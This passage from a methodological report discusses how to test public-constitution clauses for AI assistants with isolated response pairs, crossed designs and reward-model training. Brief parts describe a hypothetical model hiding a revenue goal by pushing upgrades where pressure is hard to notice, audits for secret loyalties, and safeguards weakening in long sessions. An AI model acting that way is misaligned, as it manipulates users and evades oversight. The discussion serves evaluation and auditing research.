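
A label should describe the comparison that people made. "The public supports balance" leaves out too much. A better label for the basic-income clause, using invented results, would be:

> On questions about disputed economic policies, US adults preferred answers that gave arguments on both sides to equally long answers that gave only one side, by 58% to 42% with ties split evenly (95% interval: 55% to 61%).

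The designer can attach a fuller record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement and clause | The original statement, the clause and the reading tested |
| Contrast | Omission: more arguments from the same side |
| Question | "Which response is better overall?", with a "no difference" option |
| Votes | 48% complying, 32% contrast, 20% no difference |
| Sample | 2,280 ratings of 114 pairs, with 20 raters per pair |
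| Raters | How the designer recruited them, when, and any exclusions |
| Separate ratings | Average for each kind of response, from different raters |
| Held fixed | Length, formatting, greeting, number of examples |
| Remaining differences | Average and interval for each attribute checked |
| Adjustment | Results with and without it, and the features included |

The designer should keep every vote, with the exact text of both responses, an anonymous code for the rater, the left–right order and the pair's position in the session. Other researchers can then treat ties differently or check for order effects.

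The label applies to the clause across the whole set of pairs. If 12 of 20 raters choose the complying response in one pair, the 95% interval for that pair runs from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to establish a preference. A developer who wants to train a model on the pairs should therefore keep the vote counts for each pair, not just the winner.

The label also doesn't describe what any particular person wants. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per participant, and using personal information improved their predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. A few votes from each rater can support a claim about a group, but they are weak evidence of how an assistant should answer one individual.

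## Clauses that cannot be isolated in a pair

A pair could test "present arguments for and against" because a writer can replace the critics' case with more arguments from supporters and change almost nothing else. Some endorsed statements can't be isolated this way, however carefully the designer works.

### What separability requires

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, define separability for texts that researchers show people to see how they react. For a text *x*, let $g_T(x)$ be 1 if the text has the feature under study and 0 if not. Let $g_U(x)$ describe the confounding features, which are all the other features that affect the reaction. The reaction *Y* of reader *i* then depends on the text only through these two:

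$$Y_i(x) = Y_i(g_T(x),\, g_U(x))$$

Separability adds two conditions. Knowing the other features must not be enough to tell whether the text has the feature under study, and adding or removing that feature must not change the others.

In one toy example, the feature is a male pronoun and the confounder is whether the sentence mentions a lawyer or doctor. Two-thirds of the sentences that mention one of these professions have a male pronoun, compared with one-third of the rest. The feature is still separable, because a writer can change "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" and leave the profession alone. In another example, the feature is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun. Changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" forces "her" to become "his", so the feature is not separable. Two features can often occur together and still be separable, as long as changing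 one doesn't force a change in the other.

For a response pair, the conditions come down to finding a complying response $x_1$ and a contrast response $x_0$ such that

$$g_T(x_1) = 1, \quad g_T(x_0) = 0, \quad g_U(x_1) = g_U(x_0)$$

A designer cannot isolate a clause if no two plausible responses meet all three requirements on the prompts where the clause matters. Using different prompts sometimes helps. For example, a writer can change only the title in "Mr. Lee met with the team" because the sentence has no pronoun, but the result applies only to sentences like that one.

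Statistical adjustment is no substitute for isolating the clause. Imai and Nakamura simulated reactions to 4,000 model-written biographies of politicians, so they knew the true effects. When the feature and the confounder were topics that shared most of their keywords, every method they tried estimated the effect poorly, and the errors grew with the confounder's influence.

The equations also only work if a single text is enough to show whether the feature is present, which it isn't for clauses about equal treatment or motives. Even when a suitable pair exists, the vote provides little information if raters can't see the difference, as when one response contains a false statistic they don't recognize.

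### Failures of principle and failures of tools

Before giving up on a clause, the designer should ask whether a skilled writer with plenty of time could write a pair that isolates it. If so, the clause is separable and the available tools are inadequate.

A designer who screens pairs with a language model might wrongly conclude that a behavior and an off-target attribute are inseparable, because some models confuse attributes that people easily tell apart. For *Value Entanglement* (2026), Cho, Li and Leshinskaya wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated morality and grammar almost independently (*r* = 0.05). Most of the open-weight models tested mixed the two up, with a correlation of 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, that model gave a grammar score of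 −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which has no errors. The closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, but some rated objects as less valuable when the sentence described a wrong.

The way software represents a text can also create the problem. Imai and Nakamura estimated how a military background in a candidate's biography changed voters' ratings on a 0 to 100 scale. Their method gave an increase of 4.9 points. For the same biographies and ratings, one older method gave a decrease of 4.3 points and another gave an increase of 45.7. The older methods had an overlap problem because their summaries of the texts were almost enough to identify which ones mentioned military service.

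A better tool or a human writer can fix both cases. The clauses in the rest of this section fail, at least partly, for reasons that a better model won't remove.

### Clauses about quality itself

Clause 31 of the public constitution favors the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible", and clause 4 favors the one with "the most good qualities". Helpfulness consists of features such as accuracy, relevance and completeness. Two responses that match on all of them are equally helpful, so the designer has nothing left to vary. If the features differ, asking which response is better nearly repeats the clause. The complying response will win, which shows only that it is a better answer.

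The closest workable test varies one component at a time. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) takes this approach to civility, which may depend on many small features of a comment. It changes mainly one targeted feature of each text. For helpfulness, the most informative components to vary are those where people disagree about what helps. In the answer about squeaking brakes, one response could use its spare sentence to explain what causes the noise, and the other could use it to explain how to check the pads at home. The designer then asks which response is more helpful.

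### Clauses that name the confound

Designers normally try to keep length, tone and the amount of help equal in both responses, but participants also endorsed statements about these qualities. They endorsed "clear and concise answers" (number 17), choosing the friendliest response (number 46), and ruling out responses that advise people on unlawful acts (number 66).

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, argue that researchers should define a treatment broadly enough to include whatever must change with it. They reanalyze an experiment in which Americans read arguments for supporting protesters in Hong Kong. A writer can add an argument about US legal commitments without changing the others. But changing a passage's ideology also changes its rhetoric, framing and substance, so those changes are part of the treatment. Similarly, a designer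 testing "be concise" does not hold length fixed, because making a response more concise changes its length.

How much else must change between the two responses depends on the clause being tested. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the parts of a text that a writer can change from those that must stay. An instructor who wants more students can make a course description less formal, but can't change the subject from Bayesian statistics to organic chemistry. Conciseness and warmth are largely matters of style, so a writer can vary them and keep the same facts. Refusing changes the content because it involves withholding help.

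A crossed set can separate refusing from rudeness. The designer varies the two features independently and writes every combination: a polite refusal, a curt refusal, a polite answer and a curt answer. Comparing the polite refusal with the polite answer shows how people react to refusal when the tone is polite. Comparing the two refusals shows how much more people penalize a refusal for being curt.

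### Clauses about treating people alike

"Everyone should be treated equally well" was one of the statements behind number 65. Suppose a user writes:

> I'm a 30-year-old woman and I've been offered a job at $60,000. Should I ask for more?

An answer suggesting $64,000 to a woman may be good advice, but the text can't show whether it treats her equally, because that depends on what the assistant would tell a man.

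The closest test uses matched prompts that differ only in the user's identity. Each prompt needs more than one response because a model's answers vary by chance. If ratings of repeated answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between two single answers has a standard deviation of 1.4 points even when the model treats both users alike. With 50 answers to each prompt, the standard error of the average gap falls to 0.2 points. The raters shouldn't see which user received which answer.

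That test measures whether a model treats people alike. To learn whether the public likes equal treatment in practice, the designer can isolate the clause by having raters compare two sets of responses. In the first set, the man and the woman are both told to ask for $67,000. In the second, one is told to ask for $70,000 and the other for $64,000, with each sex getting the lower figure in half the comparisons. The average advice is the same, so the sets differ mainly in equality.

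Huang and colleagues similarly relied on many responses when they tested their models for social bias. They asked questions that leave out key information, to see whether a model fills the gap with a stereotype. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories.

The matched identity must be irrelevant to a good answer. Principle 14 of the public constitution calls for responses adapted to people with disabilities, so a wheelchair user asking for a walking route should get a different answer than someone who can climb stairs.

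### Priority rules

Some statements give one value priority over another. Huang and colleagues included two opposing examples among their initial statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached the cutoff for agreement across opinion groups, and the finished constitution left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

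OpenAI's Model Spec ranks some values. When its rules against lying and in favor of warmth conflict, it allows politeness but not white lies that could work against the user's interests. Principle 39 of the public constitution includes both kindness and honesty without ranking them.

A designer might test "honesty before warmth" by comparing a plain honest answer with a warm white lie. If the honest answer wins, raters may treat honesty as a priority, or they may be trading the two values off and have found the lie not warm enough to make up for its dishonesty. The designer can't distinguish these explanations with one pair, but can with a set of four responses that crosses honesty with warmth.

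Suppose a user writes:

> I sent off a job application yesterday and I'm so nervous! My first line was "I am writting to apply for the job of office manger." Did that sound okay?

Because the letter has already gone, a reasonable person might defend a white lie. The designer writes two versions of each sentence, all 13 words long:

| Feature | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Honest | It has two spelling mistakes, "writting" and "manger", and some employers will notice. |
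| White lie | It sounded fine, and I don't see anything that an employer would mind. |
| Warm | Waiting to hear back is horrible, and I really hope you get it. |
| Plain | Employers often take a week or two to reply to a job application. |

Each response combines one of the first two sentences with one of the last two. The raters compare the responses in pairs, and the designer converts the votes to Bradley–Terry scores. Here are two invented sets of results:

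| Response | Raters put honesty first | Raters trade the two off |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and warm | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Honest and plain | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| White lie and warm | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| White lie and plain | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the plain honest answer beats the warm lie by 0.4, or 60% of votes. The difference appears in the interaction, which measures how much more warmth is worth in an honest answer than in a lie. Let $s(h, w)$ be the score, with *h* = 1 for honest and *w* = 1 for warm:

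$$I = [s(1,1) - s(1,0)] - [s(0,1) - s(0,0)]$$

In the first column, warmth adds 0.6 to an honest answer but 0.1 to a lie, so the interaction is 0.5. In the second, warmth adds 0.6 to both, so the interaction is zero.

If doubling the warmth doubles its effect, a lie with twice the warmth scores 0.2 in the first column and still loses to the plain honest answer, which gets 57% of votes. In the second column, the same lie scores 1.2 and wins with 55%. Only the first group of raters is behaving as if it had a priority rule. Raters who trade honesty off against warmth can produce the same ranking of the four responses, so the ranking alone isn't enough to show that raters follow such a rule.

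The honest answers are also more useful, since the user could send a corrected letter. That advantage inflates the 0.4, but it does not affect the interaction if it adds the same number of points to warm and plain answers.

Interactions take more data to detect. An interaction of 0.5 requires about 530 independent ratings for 80% power, split between the two comparisons of a warm response with a plain one, while the 0.4 lead requires only 194. The designer also needs many prompts, including some with higher stakes, because people who tolerate a white lie about a job application may not tolerate one about a medical test.

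Other priority rules concern who gave an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer tells the model to act as a math tutor and never give the full solution, and a student tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints because developers outrank users. If the student had asked for hints and the developer had asked for full solutions, the same hints would break the rule. The designer can test the rule with matched prompts that swap the developer's and student's instructions.

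### Truth that raters cannot check

The clause "as truthful as possible" in number 16 is easy to separate from everything else. The basic-income answer mentions that Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people, and changing that to 20,000 leaves the tone and structure the same. But few raters know the right number, so if the vote is even, they may care a great deal about truth and not have noticed the error.

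Imai and Nakamura extend their method to features that readers perceive differently. They use the actual feature as an instrument, meaning something that shifts people's perceptions without affecting their reactions in any other way. In the simplest case,

$$\text{effect of noticing} = \frac{\text{change in vote share}}{\text{change in share who notice}}$$

Suppose 6% of raters notice the wrong figure and the accurate response wins 53% of votes. The error moved the vote 3 points from an even split. Dividing that by the 6% who noticed gives a shift of 50 points among them, which means they all chose the accurate response. The estimate would be very imprecise because so few raters noticed.

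It is usually better to recruit experts or to give raters the results of a fact-check. Showing the fact-check to one group but not another reveals how much people's preferences depend on knowing what is accurate. Almost everyone will prefer a true figure to a false one once they know which is which, so it is more useful to compare a precise answer with a simpler one that is slightly wrong.

For training, a developer can have fact-checkers label each response as accurate or inaccurate instead of holding a public vote. Testing number 68, which is about not giving information without high confidence in it, requires many answers. If a model says it is 90% sure of each of 200 answers, about 180 should be right.

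### Effects over time

Number 34 favors the response "most likely to promote good mental health". Raters comparing two replies to a lonely user can say which seems kinder or wiser, but not which will leave the user better off in three months. A reply that comforts the user tonight may also encourage them to talk to the assistant instead of calling a friend.

If the effect builds up within a conversation, the designer can test whole conversations. Nakamura and Imai require separability only within each step of a sequence, so later steps can change as a result of the treatment. If a warm first reply leads a user to confide more in the second message, that is part of the effect of warmth. In the Hong Kong experiment, which surveyed about 4,000 people, they found that the effect of mentioning US commitments depended on where the argument appeared in the text. The effect of a warning or an expression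 of sympathy may likewise depend on when it comes in a conversation.

The designer can script the user's messages or let people chat freely. Scripted messages make the conversations easier to compare but prevent users from reacting to what the assistant says. Free conversations keep those reactions but soon differ in many other ways. Long conversations also matter because very long sessions may weaken a model's safeguards in ways that evaluations miss, as Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out. Guo and Wolfe wrote short conversations as test prompts for the Model Spec and plan to add longer ones.

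Effects that take weeks to appear need a long-run study. The designer randomly assigns people to one of two versions of an assistant and measures their well-being before and after. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation requires about 1,570 people in each group to complete the study. The result applies to each version of the assistant as a whole, so it can't show which response in a particular pair was better for anyone's mental health.

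### Motives, training and deployment

Under number 19, the better response is the one "least intended to bully anyone", and under number 36 it is the one with "the least jealousy towards humans". A reader cannot determine intentions or jealousy from a text with any certainty.

OpenAI says some of its commitments "go beyond directly measurable model behavior". One is that in products such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (instructions from OpenAI to the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity. Another is that it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

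The Model Spec illustrates the rule about revenue with a user on the free plan who is short of money and wonders about upgrading. The compliant answer says that the free plan may be enough, and the violating one says "You should definitely upgrade!" Raters' choices between them will show whether they like pushy sales advice, but not whether the model has a revenue goal. A model with such a goal could give the compliant answer here and push upgrades where the pressure is harder to notice. Recommending the paid plan isn't proof of the goal either, since a model could do so because the user needs it.

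Matched prompts can provide some evidence. The designer could ask the model about two subscription plans with the same features and prices, one from the model's developer and one from a competitor, and see whether the advice consistently favors the developer. Even if it does, the preference could have come from the training text without anyone intending it.

Audits give more direct evidence about the commitment itself. Chan distinguishes evidence about how a model behaves from evidence about the processes its developer follows. Process evidence could include an audit of the training data for secret loyalties or a published system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a deployed model receives. Hardware could confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Such evidence matters because an unauthorized change to the system prompt led xAI's model Grok to make frequent antisemitic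 comments in July 2025. Chan acknowledges that developers could misreport their processes and that outsiders may struggle to check them.

### Should people rate bundles as bundles?

Someone could object that separating behaviors is misguided, because users never encounter refusal without the loss of help and rarely encounter balance without extra length. On this view, designers should keep each behavior together with its usual effects and ask people to rate the combination.

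The objection is valid for changes that have to happen together. For example, no two responses could differ in whether they refuse and still give the same amount of help. Rating several changes as a bundle also suits a developer choosing between two finished models.

Many features appear together only out of habit. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) also separates a feature's isolated effect from the effect of everything that comes with it. The politicians' biographies that mention military service also differ from the others in education, family details and length. A campaign that compared ratings of the two kinds of biography would be measuring the combined effect of all these differences. But adding a candidate's army service to a leaflet doesn't give the candidate a law degree, so the comparison could badly mislead the campaign.

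The designer can test whether a bundle is stable by having different models or people write it. Suppose friendly wording adds 0.5 to a response's score. One model makes room for it by cutting useful facts, which costs 0.7, and another keeps the facts:

| Writer | Friendly wording | Missing facts | Total | Share choosing the friendly response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 45% |
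| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |

Someone who rated only the first model's bundles would report that people dislike friendliness. If several writers' bundles give similar results, rating the bundle as a whole is reasonable, and the report should say what the bundle contained. If the results differ this much, the designer needs to separate the parts before drawing any conclusion about the clause.

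### Sorting the clauses

A designer can sort each clause by asking these questions in order:

1. **Does one response, read with its prompt, settle whether the assistant followed the clause?** If not, use matched prompts for differences between users, whole conversations for behavior that builds up over several turns, a long-run study for later effects, and an audit for motives, training or deployment.
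2. **Would ordinary raters notice a violation?** If not, recruit experts or provide a fact-check.
3. **Does the clause rank two values?** If so, write a crossed set of four responses and estimate the interaction.
4. **Is the clause another way of saying "good"?** If so, test its components.
5. **Could a skilled writer change the behavior and leave every feature on the fixed list alone?** If so, make an isolated pair, even if a person has to write it. If not, take the features that must change off the list, test the bundle and name its contents in the result.

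For some clauses, the designer should not label either response as better. These include clauses that need evidence from an audit or a long-run study, clauses that would leave raters guessing about facts, and clauses about the product rather than the model's answers. Huang and colleagues removed statements saying that the AI should report illegal activity or keep up with current events, because both require mechanisms that a constitution can't provide.

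Labels can do harm in these cases. If raters had to pick the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", they would probably choose one that expresses admiration for people. A model trained on such choices would learn to express admiration, whatever its motives.

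## Whether results from isolated pairs hold for ordinary responses

Suppose a designer has isolated a clause and 60% of raters prefer the complying response. A developer would like to conclude that the assistant's ordinary answers will improve if they follow the clause more often. That conclusion needs three further assumptions:

- The behavior helps other responses about as much as it helped the tested ones.
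- People choose between responses in a survey for the same reasons that would move them as users.
- A model trained on the pairs learns to value the behavior without misjudging everything else that makes a response good.

### Smith and Jones

Moral philosophers have argued about the first assumption for decades, because they also reason from pairs of cases that differ in one respect. The best-known pair comes from James Rachels, who asked in 1975 whether killing someone is worse in itself than letting them die. In one case, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. In the other, Jones plans to do the same to his cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown when he could easily lift him out.

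Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that if most killings are worse, other factors must explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls this method the contrast strategy. It works like an isolated pair, with the motive and the outcome held fixed.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejects the inference. His argument runs roughly as follows:

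1. Rachels moves from one pair of cases to all cases. He therefore needs the premise that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair where it alone varies.
2. That premise depends on treating the moral status of an act as a sum, in which each factor adds or subtracts its own amount whatever else is present.
3. Other pairs, matched just as carefully, give the opposite verdict.
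4. If one pair could settle the question, the two sets of pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die. So one pair can't settle it.
5. Nothing requires the factors to add up. They might multiply, or one might cancel another.

Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, gives the kind of pair that step 3 needs. In the first version, you are driving two badly injured people to the hospital when you see a boulder rolling toward Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If you stop to save him, your passengers will die, so you drive on. In the second version, the boulder is blocking the road, and you can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie. One person dies and two live in both versions, but only driving on seems permissible.

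The same disagreement applies to scores for responses. Let *c* be 1 if a response follows the clause and 0 if not, and let *z* stand for everything else about the response and its prompt. The two views are

$$\text{additive: } s(c,z) = f(z) + \beta c \qquad \text{context-dependent: } s(c,z) = f(z) + \beta(z)\,c$$

If the first equation is right, every isolated pair estimates the same β, so one good pair with enough raters would suffice. If the second is right, a pair estimates the effect only at its own *z*. Double rewriting relies on an assumption similar to the first equation when it cancels the effects of unrequested changes.

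Kagan's objection applies to generalizing from the tested pair, not to the result for that pair. If raters prefer the answer with the caveat, then the caveat helped that answer, but their preference doesn't show that it would help another.

### Replies to Kagan

In one reply, *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (Perrett, 1996) defends Rachels's method only as a way to find out whether killing and letting die differ intrinsically, that is, solely because one is an act and the other an omission. Someone could accept this and still think that killing is worse in combination with other factors. This narrower claim may satisfy a philosopher, but it doesn't help a developer, whose users only see behaviors in combination.

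Another reply is to describe the factors better. Happiness seems to make things better when a good person is happy and worse when a vicious person is, which looks like a counterexample to additivity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz answers that what counts is whether people get what they deserve, and he treats additivity more as a rule for organizing our values than as a discovery about them. A designer can reword a clause in the same way. If raters like some caveats and dislike others, perhaps the clause should read "mention doubts that could change what the user does", which might help in every context. But the designer would have to test the original clause in several contexts to discover that raters respond this way. Nobody voted for the new wording, and it would also need its own test.

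A third possibility is that the conflicting verdicts come from a faulty pair. Scott Hill argued in 2018 that Smith and Jones are not properly matched, because Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill's later paper, *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, discusses versions in which a coin toss accounts for the difference between the two men's acts. Killing then seems no worse than letting die. Hill replies that drawing attention to luck makes even very different acts seem alike. Of two equally reckless drunk drivers, the one who kills a family seems to have done something worse, until someone points out that only luck separates them. The coin-toss cases therefore can't test whether killing is worse than letting die, because they would give the same result either way.

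Woollard quotes a simpler comparison from Richard Trammell, that two different wines may taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. Similarly, if both responses in a pair contain the same glaring error, raters may choose "no difference" because neither is useful to them, whatever they think of the caveat. When results conflict, the designer should reread the pairs for problems like this before deciding that the behavior's effect depends on context.

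The philosopher Warren Quinn objected to the question Rachels asked. In his view, killing is harder to justify than letting die, but an unjustified killing need not be worse than an unjustified letting die. Similarly, the police can more easily justify entering your home without permission than ordinary citizens can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Two responses that break different clauses might likewise seem equally bad even though one clause should be much easier to outweigh. To find out what can outweigh a clause, the designer has to set it against a competing benefit, as in the crossed set on honesty and warmth.

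None of these replies gives a designer a reason to rely on a single context. Woollard also warns that a contrast shows only that people treat a distinction as important, not that it is important. This gap is serious in an argument about morality but smaller here, because the designer is trying to find out what people prefer.

### A caveat that helps one answer and hurts another

Take an invented clause, "The AI should say when it could be wrong", and two prompts. One user writes, "My knee has hurt for two weeks, ever since I took up running. What could it be?" The answer runs to 200 words, with several possible causes, some exercises and the signs that call for a doctor. The other asks, "How many ounces are in a pound?" and the answer is "There are 16 ounces in a pound." The designer adds one 13-word sentence to each response:

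| Prompt | Complying response adds | Contrast response adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sore knee | "I could be wrong about the cause, because I can't examine your knee." | "New runners often get sore knees when they increase their distance too quickly." |
| Ounces | "I could be wrong about this, so please check it against another source." | "A kilogram is a little over 35 ounces, which is about 2.2 pounds." |

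In the long answer, the caveat takes up little space and gives the user a reason not to settle on one explanation. In the short one, it is nearly twice as long as the answer and casts doubt on something that isn't in doubt. Suppose the designer tests 50 prompts of each type, with the same number of raters for every pair and no ties:

| Prompt type | Pairs | Raters who prefer the caveat |
|---|---|---|
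| Medical questions with long answers | 50 | 75% |
| Factual questions with short answers | 50 | 45% |
| All | 100 | 60% |

The 60% is an average of 75% for one type of question and 45% for the other, and it depends on the designer's decision to use equal numbers of each. If only a tenth of the questions an assistant receives are like the one about the knee, the average becomes 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 45%, or 48%, and a model that adds the caveat to every answer does slightly worse than one that never adds it. A model that adds it only to the medical answers does better than both.

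The table can't explain the difference, because the medical answers were long and the factual ones short. The designer should therefore vary the base response, meaning the response to which the behavior is added or from which it is removed. Writing short medical answers and long factual ones might give these results:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 68% | 75% |
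| Factual question | 45% | 52% |

Here the subject makes a 23-point difference and the length only 7, so a developer should decide by subject. Base responses can also vary in quality. A caveat may reassure readers when an answer is careful but make a vague answer look worse, so it helps to start from several models' responses, including some mediocre ones.

With more than a few prompt types, the analysis can include a term for each:

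$$\log\frac{P_{ijk}}{1 - P_{ijk}} = \beta + b_k + u_i + v_j$$

As before, β is the average lead, $u_i$ belongs to the rater and $v_j$ to the pair. The new term, $b_k$, is how far the lead on prompts of type *k* is above or below β. The designer should report the spread of these terms as well as β. If the average lead is 0.4, or 60% of votes, and the true leads vary across prompt types with a standard deviation of 0.5, then raters disfavor the behavior on about 21% of types, assuming a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.1, they almost never do.

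Detecting a difference between prompt types takes more data than detecting an overall preference. Detecting a 60% preference takes 194 independent ratings, but detecting a difference between 65% and 55% takes about 373 for each prompt type. With 20 raters per pair and a within-pair correlation of 0.1, the larger requirement comes to about 55 pairs per type. It makes sense to pick a few types in advance, including some where the clause seems likely to fail.

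### Whether survey choices match real ones

The second assumption is that raters choose as they would when the outcome matters. They may not, because a choice in a survey has no consequences. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) checks this against real votes in Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums on immigrants' citizenship applications until 2003. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected applicants one at a time by secret ballot. The researchers knew what information the leaflets contained, so they could estimate how much each attribute affected the vote.

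In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Each person judged hypothetical applicants on ten screens. The applicants varied at random in seven attributes: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. The researchers assigned people to one of five formats and gave a separate sample, mostly recruited through a university in Zurich, only the forced choice. They then compared 21 estimated effects with those from the real votes:

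| Format | Average gap, in percentage points | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 |
| One applicant in a paragraph, accept or reject | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 |
| University sample: two applicants in a table, choose one | 7 | 28 |

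In the referendums, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best format reproduced this gap almost exactly, even though the subject was sensitive and more than ten years had passed. The single-paragraph format, which most resembled the leaflets, showed no clear effect of origin.

Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that comparing two applicants made people pay more attention. In the best format, which showed applicants in pairs, 56% of participants accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 70% or more when applicants appeared one at a time. This is a point in favor of side-by-side comparisons, despite the worry about distinction bias.

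The 2-point figure doesn't carry over directly to isolated pairs of AI responses. The applicants differed in up to seven ways at once, so each effect is an average over many combinations of the other attributes. This supports testing a behavior on varied base responses more than relying on any single isolated pair. The best format also let people accept or reject both applicants, and the average gap doubled when they had to choose one. Asking "Which response is better overall?" is closer to that forced choice, though a "no difference" option makes it less strict. A designer could also ask whether each response in the pair would be acceptable.

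The survey was much worse at predicting overall levels. The best format implied that about 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. Similarly, a result of 58% to 42% can show that a behavior matters without predicting how many users will be satisfied. The university sample's results are a reason not to use whichever raters are easiest to recruit.

A larger difference is that the Swiss voters had roughly the same information in both settings. A user who asks an assistant about their own sore knee knows how it feels and may find out later whether the advice worked, while a rater comparing two answers lacks that information. A closer benchmark would randomly assign users to receive answers with or without the caveat and compare what they do next, such as whether they ask the same question again.

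### What reward models learn from controlled pairs

The third assumption concerns training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on controlled pairs together with ordinary ones. Their method, Crome, starts with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ordinary pairs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that should decide which answer is better, such as factuality and relevance, and then helps to make two kinds of pair:

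- **Causal pairs.** Gemini rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one quality. The original and the rewrite form a pair, and the label favors the one with more of that quality.
- **Neutral pairs.** Two answers appear under an unrelated question, and the label is a tie.

The neutral pairs deal with off-target differences that nobody has identified. Suppose Gemini makes an answer about basic income clearer and also makes it longer. The causal pair rewards both changes. If the same two answers then appear under "How do I boil an egg?", neither is relevant, so clarity about basic income should count for nothing, but one answer is still longer. By labeling the pair a tie, the researchers teach the model that length alone earns no points. For a gap of Δ between the two scores, the penalty on a tied pair is

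$$L_{tie} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark for measuring how well models pick the better of two answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by models built on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

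| Category | Ordinary pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

When the models scored each answer separately, Crome still had the best average, but it scored 3.3 points below RRM on difficult chat and 0.9 points below on ordinary chat. On a second benchmark, which alters the inputs by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text, the version of Crome that compares answers directly did best on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration.

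In another test, closer to ordinary use, a Gemma model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. GPT-4 judged Crome's pick better in 44.8% of comparisons and the standard reward model's pick better in 21.9%, with the rest tied. So adding controlled pairs to the training data also helped the reward model choose among ordinary answers.

The neutral pairs contributed to this. Srivastava and colleagues trained a version without them, and it did worse than every version with some kind of neutral pair. But their method needs care when a clause is about style. If the clause is "be friendly", a tie between a friendly and a curt answer to an unrelated question could teach the model to ignore the friendliness that people endorsed.

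### Why training should also include ordinary pairs

Crome's training data included the original ordinary pairs, so its results don't show how a model would do with controlled pairs alone. There is a reason to expect trouble. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. The gap between responses A and B is then

$$s_A - s_B = \sum_k w_k\,(x_{k,A} - x_{k,B})$$

where $x_{k,A}$ is how much of feature *k* response A has and $w_k$ is how much people value it. An isolated pair removes nearly all of these differences but one, so the vote reveals the weight of the target behavior and almost nothing about the others.

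Suppose balance adds 0.4 to a response's score and a false statistic subtracts 2. In an ordinary pair, one answer about basic income is balanced but includes a false statistic, and the other is one-sided but accurate. The true gap is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, so only 17% of raters who know about the error would choose the balanced answer. A reward model that had learned only about balance would put the gap at +0.4 and predict 60%. The mistake would probably be smaller in practice, because a reward model usually starts as a language model that already has some ability to recognize good answers. But training on thousands of pairs in which accuracy never varies doesn't teach it to use that ability.

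A model trained only on ordinary pairs can learn how people trade accuracy against balance, but it may attribute the effects of length and evidence to balance. In a mixture, the controlled pairs can separate features that usually occur together, while the ordinary pairs show how much each feature matters when they conflict.

Developers have to find the right proportions by experiment. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for example, retraining on edited pairs overcorrected for structure. A developer can check for such problems by setting aside some isolated pairs and some ordinary pairs before training, then testing each mixture on both. The isolated pairs should also come from every prompt type in the study, with the labels that raters gave there. In the invented caveat example, raters would prefer the response with the caveat in most medical pairs and the one without it in most short factual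 pairs, so the model could learn when a caveat is worth adding.
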